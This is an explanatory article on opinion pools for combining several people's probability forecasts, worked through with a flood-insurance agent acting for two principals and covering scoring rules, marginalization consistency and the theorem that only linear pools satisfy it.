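# Linear, logarithmic and other opinion pools for agents acting on group forecasts

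## What an opinion pool is and why an agent may need one

An opinion pool is a rule that turns the probabilities several people give to the same possibilities into one set of probabilities for the group. Statisticians and philosophers have studied such rules since at least the 1960s, mostly to combine experts' judgements. An agent, human or AI, can also use them when it has to act for people who disagree about the facts.

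Suppose an agent manages a fund for Ana and Ben, who own property beside a river. Ana and Ben are the agent's principals, meaning the people on whose behalf it acts. They give these probabilities for next season:

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Minor flood | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Major flood | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A major flood would cost the fund $100,000. The agent can buy a policy that covers the whole loss for $10,000, and a minor flood does no damage worth insuring. The agent compares the options by their expected utility. For each option, it assigns a number to how good each possible result would be for the members, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products. Measured in dollars, buying the policy is worth −10,000 whether or not there is a major flood. Going without is worth −1,000 by Ana's probabilities and −40,000 by Ben's.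 Ana would decline the policy and Ben would buy it, but the agent has to make a single decision for the fund.

The agent needs a single probability for a major flood, and that probability depends on the pooling rule. The linear pool, which averages the two members' probabilities, gives 0.205. The logarithmic pool, which takes a geometric average and rescales, gives about 0.076. Going without the policy is worth −20,500 under the linear pool and about −7,600 under the logarithmic one. The agent therefore buys the policy if it uses the linear pool but declines it if it uses the logarithmic pool, even though both pools use the same table and count Ana and Ben equally.

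*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) describes a family of rules that keep the disagreement in the result. If one person thinks a claim 20% likely and another 40%, the group's opinion is the whole interval between. For Ana and Ben, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.40. This records their views more faithfully than a single number would, but the policy is worth buying only above 0.10, which falls inside the interval, so the agent would still need another rule to decide. Elkin and Pettigrew also list reasons to pool that don't involve a purchase, such as revising one's own opinion on learning that others disagree, or briefing a policymaker, where the answer can be left vague.

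### The basic terms

An outcome is one of a list of possibilities, exactly one of which will come true. The river example has three outcomes. An event is any set of outcomes. For example, "some flood" is the event containing a minor flood and a major flood, and its probability is the sum of theirs, which is 0.10 for Ana and 0.50 for Ben. A probability distribution assigns each outcome a number between zero and one so that the numbers add up to one, as they do in each column of the table.

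The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If Ana gives a flood a probability of 0.10 and Ben gives it 0.50, Ana's odds are 0.10/0.90, or one to nine, and Ben's are one to one. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about −2.20 for Ana and 0 for Ben. Probabilities equally far above and below one half have log odds of equal size and opposite sign.

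A weight is how much a member's forecast counts in the pool. In the linear and logarithmic pools, weights are never negative and add up to 1. Ana and Ben have 0.5 each. If their weights were 1 and 0, the pool would use only one of their forecasts.

The likelihood of an outcome, given some evidence, is the probability of seeing that evidence if that outcome occurs. Suppose an upstream gauge reads high in the autumn, and the chance of such a reading is 0.2 before a season with no flood, 0.4 before a minor flood and 0.8 before a major one. (Likelihoods need not add to one.) Bayesian updating multiplies each outcome's probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add to one. Ana's products are 0.180, 0.036 and 0.008, which total 0.224, so her probability of a major flood rises from 0.01 to 0.008/0.224, or about 0.036. Ben's rises from 0.40 to about 0.70.

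Ana and Ben used the same three likelihoods there, and much of the theory of pooling assumes that group members will. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), the standard modern introduction, says that members may start from different probabilities but must agree on how strongly new information counts as evidence. That is reasonable for a series of coin tosses, but less so if Ben thinks the gauge is broken.

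### Scoring a forecast

When the season is over, the agent can grade what Ana and Ben told it. A scoring rule turns a forecast and the outcome that occurred into a number. The obvious rule is to give forecasters the probability they assigned to what happened, but this rewards exaggeration, as Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows with a weather forecaster. Ben's numbers make the same point. If he reports honestly, he expects a score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.42. If he reports that no flood is certain, he expects 0.50. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: forecasters who want the best expected score, by their own probabilities, do best to report those probabilities. (Neyman uses "principal" for the person who asks for the forecast. In the flood example that person is the agent, and the principals are the forecasters.)

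The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, after G. W. Brier, who published it in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. It measures the squared distance between the forecast and a perfect one. If x is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the score is

−[(1 − x)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all the other outcomes].

If there is no flood, Ana scores −(0.10² + 0.09² + 0.01²) = −0.018, close to the maximum of zero. If there is a major flood, she scores −(0.99² + 0.90² + 0.09²) = −1.80, close to the minimum of −2. Neyman uses the minus sign so that higher scores are better. Many forecasting studies omit it, so lower scores are better, and many count only the "yes" side of yes-or-no questions, which halves the figure. Brier scores from different sources are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version.

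The log score is ln(x), the natural logarithm of the probability x that the forecaster gave to what occurred. Ana gets −0.11 if there is no flood and −4.61 if there is a major one. Apart from rescaled versions of itself, the log score is the only proper score that does not depend on how the forecaster spread the rest of the probability. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome zero probability gets minus infinity.

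The Brier score and the log score treat small probabilities differently. Suppose Ana had lowered her probability of a major flood from 0.01 to 0.001 and moved the difference to "no flood". After a major flood, her Brier score would be −1.83, hardly worse than before, while her log score would fall from −4.61 to −6.91. Neyman recommends the log score where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters, as it usually does for insurance.

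The agent can't use either score to decide in advance whom to believe. By Ana's probabilities, her forecast should get a Brier score of −0.18 on average and Ben's −0.49. By Ben's probabilities, his should get −0.58 and hers −0.89. Each expects to outscore the other, as any two people who disagree will under any proper score. The agent has to choose a pool before it sees what the river does, and even afterwards one season would be weak evidence.

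### Three questions that decide which rule fits

Dietrich and List argue that no single rule suits every case, and that the choice depends on three questions about the group and what it wants from the pool.

A pool can be a compromise or a consensus. In a compromise, members keep their own opinions, and the pooled probabilities apply only when someone speaks or acts for the group. In a consensus, members adopt the pooled probabilities as their own. The fund's pool is a compromise. Ana still believes that a major flood has a 1% chance, and she will judge the agent's purchases by that belief rather than by the pool. An agent in this position can follow its rule perfectly and still do things that one or even all of its principals would call a mistake.

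Should the pool be fair or accurate? A fair pool represents the members' opinions, perhaps with equal weights because each member has an equal stake. An accurate pool tracks the truth, so it should give more weight to members who know more. If Ben is a hydrologist and Ana has never seen the river, accuracy is a reason to give Ben more weight, while fairness may require equal weights because half of the money is Ana's. Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling can be justified as fair but not as accurate, even when the better-informed members get larger weights. For accuracy, they favour the logarithmic pool and the multiplicative pool, which multiplies the members' probabilities instead of averaging them. The choice between these two depends on the last question.

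The right group probability depends on whether the members' information overlaps. Suppose now that Ana and Ben both began with a probability of 0.10 for a major flood and both now say 0.40. If they read the same report, the group should also say 0.40. If Ana read about the snowpack and Ben about a failing dam, and the two facts are independent evidence, the group knows more than either member. Each fact multiplied the odds of a major flood by six, from 1/9 to 2/3. Together they multiply the odds by 36, from 1/9 to 4, so the probability should be 0.80. Any average of 0.40 and 0.40 is 0.40, so no averaging rule, linear or geometric, can produce 0.80.

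Dietrich and List therefore recommend the logarithmic pool where everyone has the same information and the multiplicative pool where all the information is private, apart from a common background. Most real groups fall between these cases. Two members may share a source that a third has not seen, or their private facts may be correlated. Neyman gives the example of a patient who takes five medical tests. The results are easy to combine if the tests are independent, but if one test tends to err whenever another does, treating them as independent makes the combined probability too extreme. Neither pool is strictly justified in these middle cases, but an agent can easily ask Ana and Ben what they have read before it picks a rule, and use their answers to judge in which direction the result is likely to be wrong.

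A more ambitious approach is supra-Bayesian pooling, in which the agent treats the members' reports as evidence and updates its own probabilities on them. In principle, this handles any pattern of overlap. But the agent would need to know how probable each combination of reports is under each outcome, and Dietrich and List doubt that such a model would be available in practice or that a group could agree on one.

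### Where pooling came from

Dietrich and List trace linear pooling to Stone in 1961 "or even Laplace", who worked on probability around 1800. Stone considered a problem very close to Ana and Ben's, in which a group must make one decision and agrees on how good each result would be but not on the probabilities. He proposed averaging the members' probabilities with fixed weights and choosing the option with the highest expected utility under that average. The rule was democratic if the weights were equal.

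In 1964 Albert Madansky started from the group's behaviour instead. His RAND report, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, introduced an axiom of group rationality, which requires the group's decisions to look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. This approach of stating the properties a rule should have and then finding which rules have them came to dominate the subject. By 1986 there was enough work for Genest and Zidek's survey, *Combining Probability Distributions*, to include a taxonomy and a long annotated bibliography. The survey mainly covered how experts' beliefs combine, and dealt with group decisions only in part. Pooling theory has kept that emphasis, and an agent that must act on a pool needs more than the theory provides.

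### Pooled forecasts at work in 2026

AI agents already trade on pooled forecasts. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting users deploy AI agents that trade on odds from Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A prediction market sells contracts that pay 100 cents if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies push the price up by buying, and those who think it is less likely push it down. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, a price of 30 cents can then be read as a probability of 30%. The price combines traders' opinions as an opinion pool would, but through trading rather than a formula with stated weights, and traders who stake more money move it further.

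Users of Public describe a strategy, for instance one tied to an interest-rate decision by the Federal Reserve. The AI turns the request into fixed rules, which may send an alert when the odds change or may buy and sell automatically. The user has to approve the rules first, and the agent cannot trade outside them. Public's agent is in an easier position than Ana and Ben's because it acts for one person at a time and owes nothing to the strangers whose opinions it pools. *Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark, gives AI models more autonomy by having them manage portfolios of prediction-market contracts with real capital.

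Some AI systems also pool their own forecasts. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether announced takeovers will go through. It runs one language model five times on the same research and takes the median forecast, so that a single odd answer cannot move the result much. By Dietrich and List's reasoning, the five forecasts rest on completely overlapping information, so their agreement is no reason for extra confidence.

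A pool produces a forecast, but the agent must still decide how to act on it. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept a trading agent's forecaster fixed and added explicit controls on which bets it took, how large they were and how much risk it carried. The agent's results improved materially, though the sample was modest.

### Three tests for a pooling rule

Three tests can help in choosing a rule for such an agent. Marginalization consistency requires that merging outcomes, such as minor and major flood into "some flood", gives the same result before pooling as after. External Bayesianity requires that updating Ana's and Ben's forecasts on shared evidence, such as the gauge reading, and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Resistance to manipulation concerns how far Ben, who wants the policy, could sway the agent's decision by reporting 0.90 for a major flood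 when he believes 0.40.

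## Computing the linear, logarithmic and other pools

Every rule here pools the same two forecasts. Ana gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to no flood, a minor flood and a major flood, and Ben gives 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. In the formulas, p₁(j) is the first member's probability of outcome j, w₁ is that member's weight, and P(j) is the group's probability of j. As before, the policy is worth buying if the group's probability of a major flood is above 0.10.

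### Averaging the forecasts

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average:

P(j) = w₁p₁(j) + w₂p₂(j) + … + wₙpₙ(j)

With weights of 0.5, the linear pool gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.700 for no flood. The same calculation gives 0.095 for a minor flood and 0.205 for a major one. These sum to one without normalization because Ana's and Ben's probabilities each do. The pooled probability of an outcome is always at least any one member's probability times that member's weight. Ben's 0.40 for a major flood therefore keeps the pooled probability at 0.20 or more, which is enough for the agent to buy the policy whatever Ana forecasts.

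The logarithmic pool uses a geometric average instead:

P(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ

The calculation has two steps. First, for each outcome, raise every member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiply the results. With two equal weights, this is the square root of the product. Then divide each answer by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. (The constant c in the formula is one divided by that total.)

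| Outcome | Ana × Ben | Square root | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.450 | 0.671 | 0.809 |
| Minor flood | 0.009 | 0.095 | 0.114 |
| Major flood | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.076 |

The square roots total 0.829, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Neyman describes a shortcut that uses ratios. Ana's forecast is 90 : 9 : 1 and Ben's is 5 : 1 : 4. Multiplying the matching terms and taking square roots gives about 21.2 : 3 : 2, so the pooled probability of a major flood is 2/26.2, which is again 0.076.

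The calculation is the same with unequal weights. If Ben had a weight of 0.75 and Ana 0.25, the linear pool would give a major flood a probability of 0.303 and the logarithmic pool would give it 0.190. With these weights, the agent would buy the policy under either rule.

### Why the logarithmic pool needs rescaling

People who recommend "the geometric mean" sometimes mean only the first step. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that its results may not be probabilities. In the flood example they add up to 0.829, which leaves about 17% of the probability unassigned.

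The mistake is harder to notice with a yes-or-no question, where people often write down only one number. In *aggregating forecasts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of their odds, 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, is about 19.9 to 1, or a 95.2% chance of rain. The plain geometric mean of 0.80 and 0.99 is 0.89, but the plain geometric mean of their chances of a dry day, 0.20 and 0.01, is 0.045, which would leave 0.955 for rain. Without rescaling, the answer depends on whether the agent asks about rain or about dry weather, while the geometric mean of odds gives rain a 95.2% chance in both cases.

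For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds, so the agent can compute it by averaging the members' log odds. Ana's log odds for a major flood are −4.60 and Ben's are −0.41. Their average is −2.50, which converts to a probability of 0.0758. This differs slightly from the 0.0763 in the three-outcome calculation because the agent has now merged "no flood" and "minor flood" before pooling, and the logarithmic pool lacks marginalization consistency.

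### Multiplying the forecasts

The multiplicative pool leaves out the roots:

P(j) = c × P₀(j) × p₁(j) × p₂(j) × … × pₙ(j)

P₀ is a fixed starting distribution. If it is uniform (the same value for every outcome), it has no effect, and the agent just rescales the products 0.450, 0.009 and 0.004 to get 0.972 for no flood, 0.019 for a minor flood and 0.009 for a major one. The probability of a major flood is slightly lower than Ana's 0.01, even though Ben's is 0.40. Both members think "no flood" is the most likely outcome, and multiplication treats their opinions as separate evidence for it.

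The uniform choice is right only if Ana and Ben began by thinking all three outcomes equally likely, and people who live beside a river wouldn't. Dietrich and List find the general answer by supposing that all n members share a prior, meaning the probabilities they held before they saw any private evidence. If none of them has any such evidence, they will all report the prior, and the group should hold it too. This happens only if P₀(j) is proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, where p is the prior probability of j. "Starting distribution" is therefore a misleading name, because P₀ is largest for the outcomes that are least likely under the prior. For two members, the rule is to multiply their probabilities, divide by the prior and rescale.

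The correction can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose the river's historical record gave both members a prior of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Dividing the three products by these priors gives 0.500, 0.1125 and 0.200, which rescale to 0.615, 0.138 and 0.246. The pooled probability of a major flood rises from 0.009 to 0.246, higher than in the linear pool. Ana only halved the record's probability of a major flood, while Ben multiplied it by twenty. An agent that doesn't know the members' prior cannot tell how much of Ana's 0.01 reflects something she learned.

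For yes-or-no questions, *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the same correction in terms of odds, as the product of the members' odds and the prior odds against the event. In the earlier example where independent evidence moved Ana and Ben from 0.10 to 0.40, the prior odds against a major flood were 9, so the combined odds are 2/3 × 2/3 × 9 = 4, which gives the correct probability of 0.80. Without the 9, the combined odds are 4/9 and the probability is 0.31, which is lower than either member's forecast even though both had evidence that made a flood more likely.

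The logarithmic and multiplicative pools belong to one family. In *Composite Bayesian inference*, Roche (2019) writes both as a product in which each source's weight is an exponent. Choosing weights that add up to one amounts to assuming that the sources repeat one another as much as possible, and it gives cautious answers. If every source instead has a weight of one, the pool treats the sources as independent and may give overconfident answers. An agent can also choose weights with a total between these two, which is a form of extremizing.

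Tammet and colleagues illustrate the difference between the logarithmic pool and the product with two test runs of an AI model that fails at an unknown rate. The model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one run and 18 of 20 in the other. Each run, starting from a flat prior, produces a probability distribution over the failure rate. The logarithmic pool of the two distributions is the same as the distribution from a single run with 15 failures in 20 tasks. Their product, once normalized, is the same as the distribution from 30 failures in 40. The logarithmic pool averages the two samples, while the product adds them, which is right only if the runs used different tasks.

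It is worth checking the exponents when these rules appear under other names. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026), a machine-learning paper, uses both "product of experts" and "logarithmic pooling" for the normalised product. In the flood example, the result is 0.076 with the square root and 0.009 without it.

A simple accuracy check may not reveal that the agent is using the wrong rule. When two equally weighted forecasters give an event 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues get 0.55 from the average, 0.57 from the geometric pool and 0.63 from the uncorrected product. They prove that for any two reports strictly between zero and one, each result is above one half exactly when the reports add up to more than one. A test that only counts how often the pooled forecast is on the right side of 50% therefore gives these rules identical scores. The rules do disagree about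 which forecasts are above the fund's threshold of 10%.

### Power pools and medians

Power pools, also known as Hölder pools, include the linear and logarithmic pools as special cases. The agent raises each probability to a chosen power α, takes the weighted average, undoes the power and rescales:

P(j) = c × [w₁p₁(j)^α + w₂p₂(j)^α + … + wₙpₙ(j)^α]^(1/α)

As the review *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) notes, α = 1 gives the linear pool, and the formula approaches the logarithmic pool as α approaches zero. Setting α to −1 gives the harmonic pool, which averages the reciprocals of the probabilities. Lower values of α give more influence to whoever reports the lowest probability:

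| α | Pool | No flood | Minor flood | Major flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 0.700 | 0.095 | 0.205 |
| 0.5 | Halfway | 0.750 | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| Approaching 0 | Logarithmic | 0.809 | 0.114 | 0.076 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 0.849 | 0.125 | 0.026 |

Medians are attractive because one extreme forecast can hardly move them. With only two members, the median is the same as the average, so suppose a third person, Cal, joins the fund and reports 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The medians are then 0.60 for no flood (Cal's forecast), 0.10 for a minor flood (Ben's) and 0.10 for a major flood (Cal's). They come from different people's forecasts and add up to only 0.80.

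The agent has to adjust the medians so that they add up to one, and the method it chooses affects whether it buys the policy. Dividing each median by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the agent buys. The agent could instead ask only whether there will be a major flood. The medians are then 0.10 for yes and 0.90 for no, which already add up to one, as medians for a yes-or-no question always do. At a probability of 0.10, the expected loss equals the premium, so the agent has no reason to prefer buying or not buying. With Cal included, the linear pool would give 0.170 and the logarithmic pool 0.086, and neither result needs this adjustment.

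### What each pool minimises

Each of the two averaging pools is the closest single forecast to the members' forecasts, but they measure closeness in opposite directions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is

KL(p, q) = the sum over all outcomes of p(j) × ln[p(j)/q(j)].

The KL divergence KL(p, q) equals the log score that a forecaster who believes p should expect to lose by reporting q. It is zero when p and q are identical, and it generally differs from KL(q, p). Neyman suggests thinking of p as the better-informed opinion and q as the rougher one.

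Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use both pools to combine language models' forecasts, with each model's wager as its weight. They note that the linear pool minimises the weighted average divergence from the members to the pool, while the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average divergence from the pool to the members. Ana's and Ben's numbers bear this out:

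| Average divergence | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| From members to pool | 0.148 | 0.231 |
| From pool to members | 0.271 | 0.188 |

The first row treats each member as possibly right. Suppose either Ana's or Ben's probabilities are the true ones, with a 50% chance of each, and the agent must report one forecast before finding out which. The linear pool gives the lowest average loss. Tammet and colleagues likewise argue that averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and the answer is "yes" with probability 0.30 for one city and 0.80 for the other, the overall probability is 0.55.

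The second row treats the pool as the truth and the members as approximations to it. The logarithmic pool is the set of probabilities that, if correct, would make Ana and Ben least wrong on average. This is a natural way to describe a compromise, but it gives the agent no reason to think the compromise is correct.

The direction of the divergence explains how one low probability affects each pool. For the linear pool, divergence is measured from the members to the pool, and it is large when the pool gives a low probability to something that a member thinks likely. Ben's 0.40 therefore keeps the linear pool high, and Ana's 0.01 does little to lower it. For the logarithmic pool, divergence is measured from the pool to the members, and it is large when the pool gives substantial probability to something that a member thinks nearly impossible, so Ana's 0.01 lowers the pool sharply. If Ana lowered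 her probability to 0.0001 and moved the difference to "no flood", the linear pool would fall only from 0.205 to 0.200, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.076 to 0.008.

Whether this is desirable depends on where the low number came from. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under Bed 1 and sees nothing, so she gives it 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other beds. Another expert does the same with Bed 2. The linear pool gives Bed 3 only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%, which is much more sensible because each low number is based on an actual search. Ana's 0.01 should be taken as seriously if she has inspected the dam. If she chose it only because she has never seen a major flood, the logarithmic pool lets her inexperience outweigh Ben's warning. A member can also deliberately report a near-zero number to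 steer the agent.

Minimising other divergences gives other pools. *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the power pools come from minimising the α-divergences, a family that runs between the two directions of KL divergence. The paper uses α = 0.5, halfway between the logarithmic and linear pools, to combine what a neural network infers from different kinds of data. With α = 0.5, Ana and Ben's pooled probability of a major flood is 0.147, so the agent buys.

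### When a member reports zero

If Ana rules out a major flood and reports 0.91, 0.09 and 0, the linear pool still gives a major flood a probability of 0.20. The logarithmic and multiplicative pools both give it zero. The logarithmic pool would do so even if Ana's weight were 0.001, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Later evidence cannot raise the probability above zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

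*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and considers it an advantage of the logarithmic pool, because it protects each member from outcomes that member detests. The argument makes sense if a member's probabilities express what the member wants. But Ana is forecasting what the river will do, and her certainty doesn't protect her or Ben from a flood.

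A probability of zero can also be exactly right. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who each see one of two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads, the other sees the second land tails, and each assigns zero to the sequences their own observation rules out. Only heads-then-tails is consistent with both observations, and the geometric pool gives it a probability of one. In their example, the linear pool gives it one third and divides the rest between two sequences, each of which one observer knows to be false.

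If the members rule out different outcomes, the logarithmic pool may not exist. Suppose Ana is certain that there will be no flood and Ben is certain that there will be one. Every product is zero, so rescaling means dividing zero by zero. Pettigrew and Weisberg require at least one outcome to which everyone gives a positive probability. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by accepting only forecasts with no zeros. Some software returns one half when one member reports zero and another reports one. Tammet and colleagues point out that this is a programmer's convention and doesn't follow from the rule.

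A common fix is to replace zeros with a small number, but the agent's choice of number largely determines the result. If the agent raises Ana's zero to 0.001 and subtracts the difference from her probability of no flood, the logarithmic pool gives a major flood a probability of 0.025. Raising the zero to 0.0001 gives 0.008, and raising it to one in a million gives 0.0008. It is better to ask Ana what she meant. If she meant "very unlikely", she can supply a number herself. If she has proof, she can show it to Ben, who will then change his forecast. If neither is possible, the agent can use the linear pool or keep a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

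### Matching the pool to the scoring rule

So far the agent has chosen a pool without considering how the forecast will be scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) defines quasi-arithmetic pooling, which assigns a pool to a proper scoring rule. It assigns the linear pool to the Brier score and the logarithmic pool to the log score.

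The quasi-arithmetic pool is the forecast whose score gap between any two outcomes is the average of the forecasters' gaps. Under the log score, Ana would score 4.50 points lower after a major flood than after no flood, because ln(0.01) is 4.50 below ln(0.90). Ben would score 0.22 lower, so the pool's gap must be 2.36. Only the logarithmic pool matches the average gap for every pair of outcomes under this score. Under the Brier score, Ana's gap between no flood and a major flood is 1.78 and Ben's is 0.20, so the average is 0.99, which is the linear pool's gap.

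In symbols, let G(p) be the score that a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting it honestly, and let g be the gradient of G, which lists how fast G changes as each probability changes. The quasi-arithmetic pool is the forecast P that satisfies

g(P) = w₁g(p₁) + w₂g(p₂) + … + wₙg(pₙ).

For the Brier score, g(p) is 2p, so the equation averages the probabilities. For the log score, g(p) is ln p + 1, so the equation averages their logarithms. The agent can rescale afterwards because adding the same constant to every entry of g makes no difference. With two outcomes, every continuous proper score has such a pool. With three or more, some scores have sets of reports for which no forecast satisfies the equation. The Brier score has a solution for any number of outcomes, as does the log score if all the reported probabilities are above zero.

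Neyman and Roughgarden's main justification for the method is a guarantee. Define the gain of a forecast as its score minus the weighted average of the members' scores. The gain depends on which outcome occurs, so each forecast has a worst case. They prove that the quasi-arithmetic pool has a better worst case than any other forecast, hence "max-min". They also prove that its gain is the same whatever happens, and that this gain is positive unless all members with positive weight report the same thing. These are the gains for Ana and Ben:

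| Outcome | Log score, logarithmic pool | Log score, linear pool | Brier score, linear pool | Brier score, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.188 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.164 |
| Minor flood | 0.188 | 0.001 | 0.078 | −0.016 |
| Major flood | 0.188 | 1.176 | 0.078 | −0.312 |

Suppose someone pays the agent by the log score, and the agent pays Ana and Ben half of what each of their own forecasts would have earned. The table shows that the agent then makes a profit of 0.188 by reporting the logarithmic pool, whichever outcome occurs. This also means that, under the log score, the pool always beats the average result of picking Ana or Ben by a coin toss and repeating that person's forecast. The pool can lose this advantage if it doesn't match the score. Under the Brier score, the logarithmic pool does worse than the coin toss if there is a flood of either kind.

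The guarantee has three limits. First, it compares the pool with the average member, and the best member can still do much better. After a major flood, Ben's log score would be −0.92 and the logarithmic pool's −2.57. Second, it takes the weights as given, so it holds even if the agent has given most of the weight to someone who knows nothing. Third, it concerns the worst case, which may not be what an agent with beliefs of its own cares about most. An agent that believed the linear pool's probabilities would expect a gain of 0.271 in log score from reporting them, more than the 0.188 that the logarithmic pool guarantees.

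The result also does not show that the pooled probability is accurate. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that their pools, like any average, may be inaccurate when members reach the same number from different evidence. The theorem applies to every proper score that has a matching pool, so the agent cannot use it to choose between the Brier score and the log score. The fund's purchase depends only on whether the pooled probability is above or below 0.10, and neither score is built around that threshold.

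### Rules, inputs and typical failures

The table gives each rule's probability of a major flood with equal weights. The entries on shared and separate evidence follow Tammet and colleagues.

| Rule | Major flood | Inputs needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.205 | Probabilities and weights | Understates the case when members have separate evidence; nearly ignores a well-founded low probability |
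| Logarithmic | 0.076 | Probabilities above zero for an agreed list of outcomes; weights | Understates the case when members have separate evidence; one careless near-zero dominates |
| Multiplicative, uniform start | 0.009 | Probabilities above zero; members who began with a uniform prior | Counts any other shared prior, and any shared evidence, more than once |
| Multiplicative, corrected for the prior | 0.246 with the river's record as prior | Probabilities above zero; the members' shared prior | Still counts shared evidence more than once; a wrong prior can reverse the decision |
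| Power pool, α = 0.5 | 0.147 | Probabilities, weights and a value for α | The agent may have no good reason for its choice of α |
| Harmonic | 0.026 | Probabilities above zero; weights | A careless low probability does even more damage than in the logarithmic pool |
| Outcome-by-outcome median | 0.125 with Cal, after rescaling | Probabilities from at least three members; a method of repair | The medians may not add up to one, and the repair can change the decision |
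| Quasi-arithmetic | 0.205 for the Brier score, 0.076 for the log score | Probabilities, weights and a proper score | The guarantee lapses if the score doesn't reflect what matters to the members |

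## Marginalization consistency and the choice of outcomes

Suppose the agent needs the probability of a flood of any size. It can pool the three outcomes and then add the two floods together. Or it can first add up each member's own flood probabilities, 0.10 for Ana and 0.50 for Ben, and pool those. The logarithmic pool gives a different answer each way:

| Pool | Pool three outcomes, then add the floods | Add the floods, then pool |
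|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Logarithmic | 0.191 | 0.250 |

Marginalization consistency requires the two columns to match. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines the property for arbitrary events, so a pool fails if there is even one mismatch. In their July 2026 paper on pooling language models' forecasts, Luo and colleagues write that the logarithmic pool "is externally Bayesian and satisfies marginalization consistency". The flood example refutes the second claim. Their results on honest reporting concern the payments to each model and don't depend on this claim, but anyone who relied on it and merged answers before pooling would get different forecasts than if they had pooled first.

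The mismatch comes from the square roots. The geometric average of the members' totals for "some flood" is √(0.10 × 0.50) = 0.224, but the geometric averages for the two separate floods are 0.095 and 0.063, which add up to only 0.158. "No flood" has 0.671 either way, so splitting "some flood" in two gives it a smaller share after rescaling. The totals would be equal if Ana and Ben agreed on how flood risk divides between minor and major, but Ana thinks a minor flood is nine times as likely as a major one, and Ben thinks a major flood is four times as likely as a minor one. Splitting an event by a coin toss that both consider fair would leave its pooled probability the same.

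Splitting one outcome into two can change the logarithmic pool's probability for another outcome, even when everyone agrees on that probability. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo and Stefan both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and Stefan gives the reverse. The logarithmic pool gives "no rain" 0.50 if the only outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", but about 0.515 if heavy and light rain are separate outcomes.

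### Why only linear pools pass

Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that only linear pools meet two conditions when there are more than two outcomes and the pool must accept any reports from its members. In Dietrich and List's statement of the theorem, the first condition is eventwise independence, which means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second is unanimity preservation, which means that if all members report the same distribution, the group adopts it. McConway also proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalization consistency.

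The proof rests on the fact that probabilities add. Let f(a, b) be the group's probability of a minor flood when Ana gives it a and Ben gives it b. Let g be the corresponding function for a major flood and h the one for a flood of any size. Then, for any reports,

h(a + c, b + d) = f(a, b) + g(c, d).

Suppose both members give a major flood zero, so that c and d are zero. If they also agree about everything else, unanimity preservation makes the group's probability of a major flood zero. By eventwise independence it must then be zero whatever they think about the other outcomes. The equation becomes h(a, b) = f(a, b). If both members rule out a minor flood instead, the same reasoning gives h = g. All three events therefore use one function, and the equation becomes

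h(a + c, b + d) = h(a, b) + h(c, d).

It follows that h(a, b) = h(a, 0) + h(0, b), so Ana's and Ben's contributions add. Each contribution is also proportional to that person's probability. (Some stranger functions add without being proportional, but they would give negative probabilities.) The group's probability is therefore w₁a + w₂b, and unanimity preservation makes the weights add up to one. Elkin and Pettigrew give a short formal proof along these lines.

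The argument needs a third outcome because, with only two, each probability determines the other. The logarithmic pool meets both conditions on a single yes-or-no question, but it can fail to meet them when the agent needs consistent answers to several related questions.

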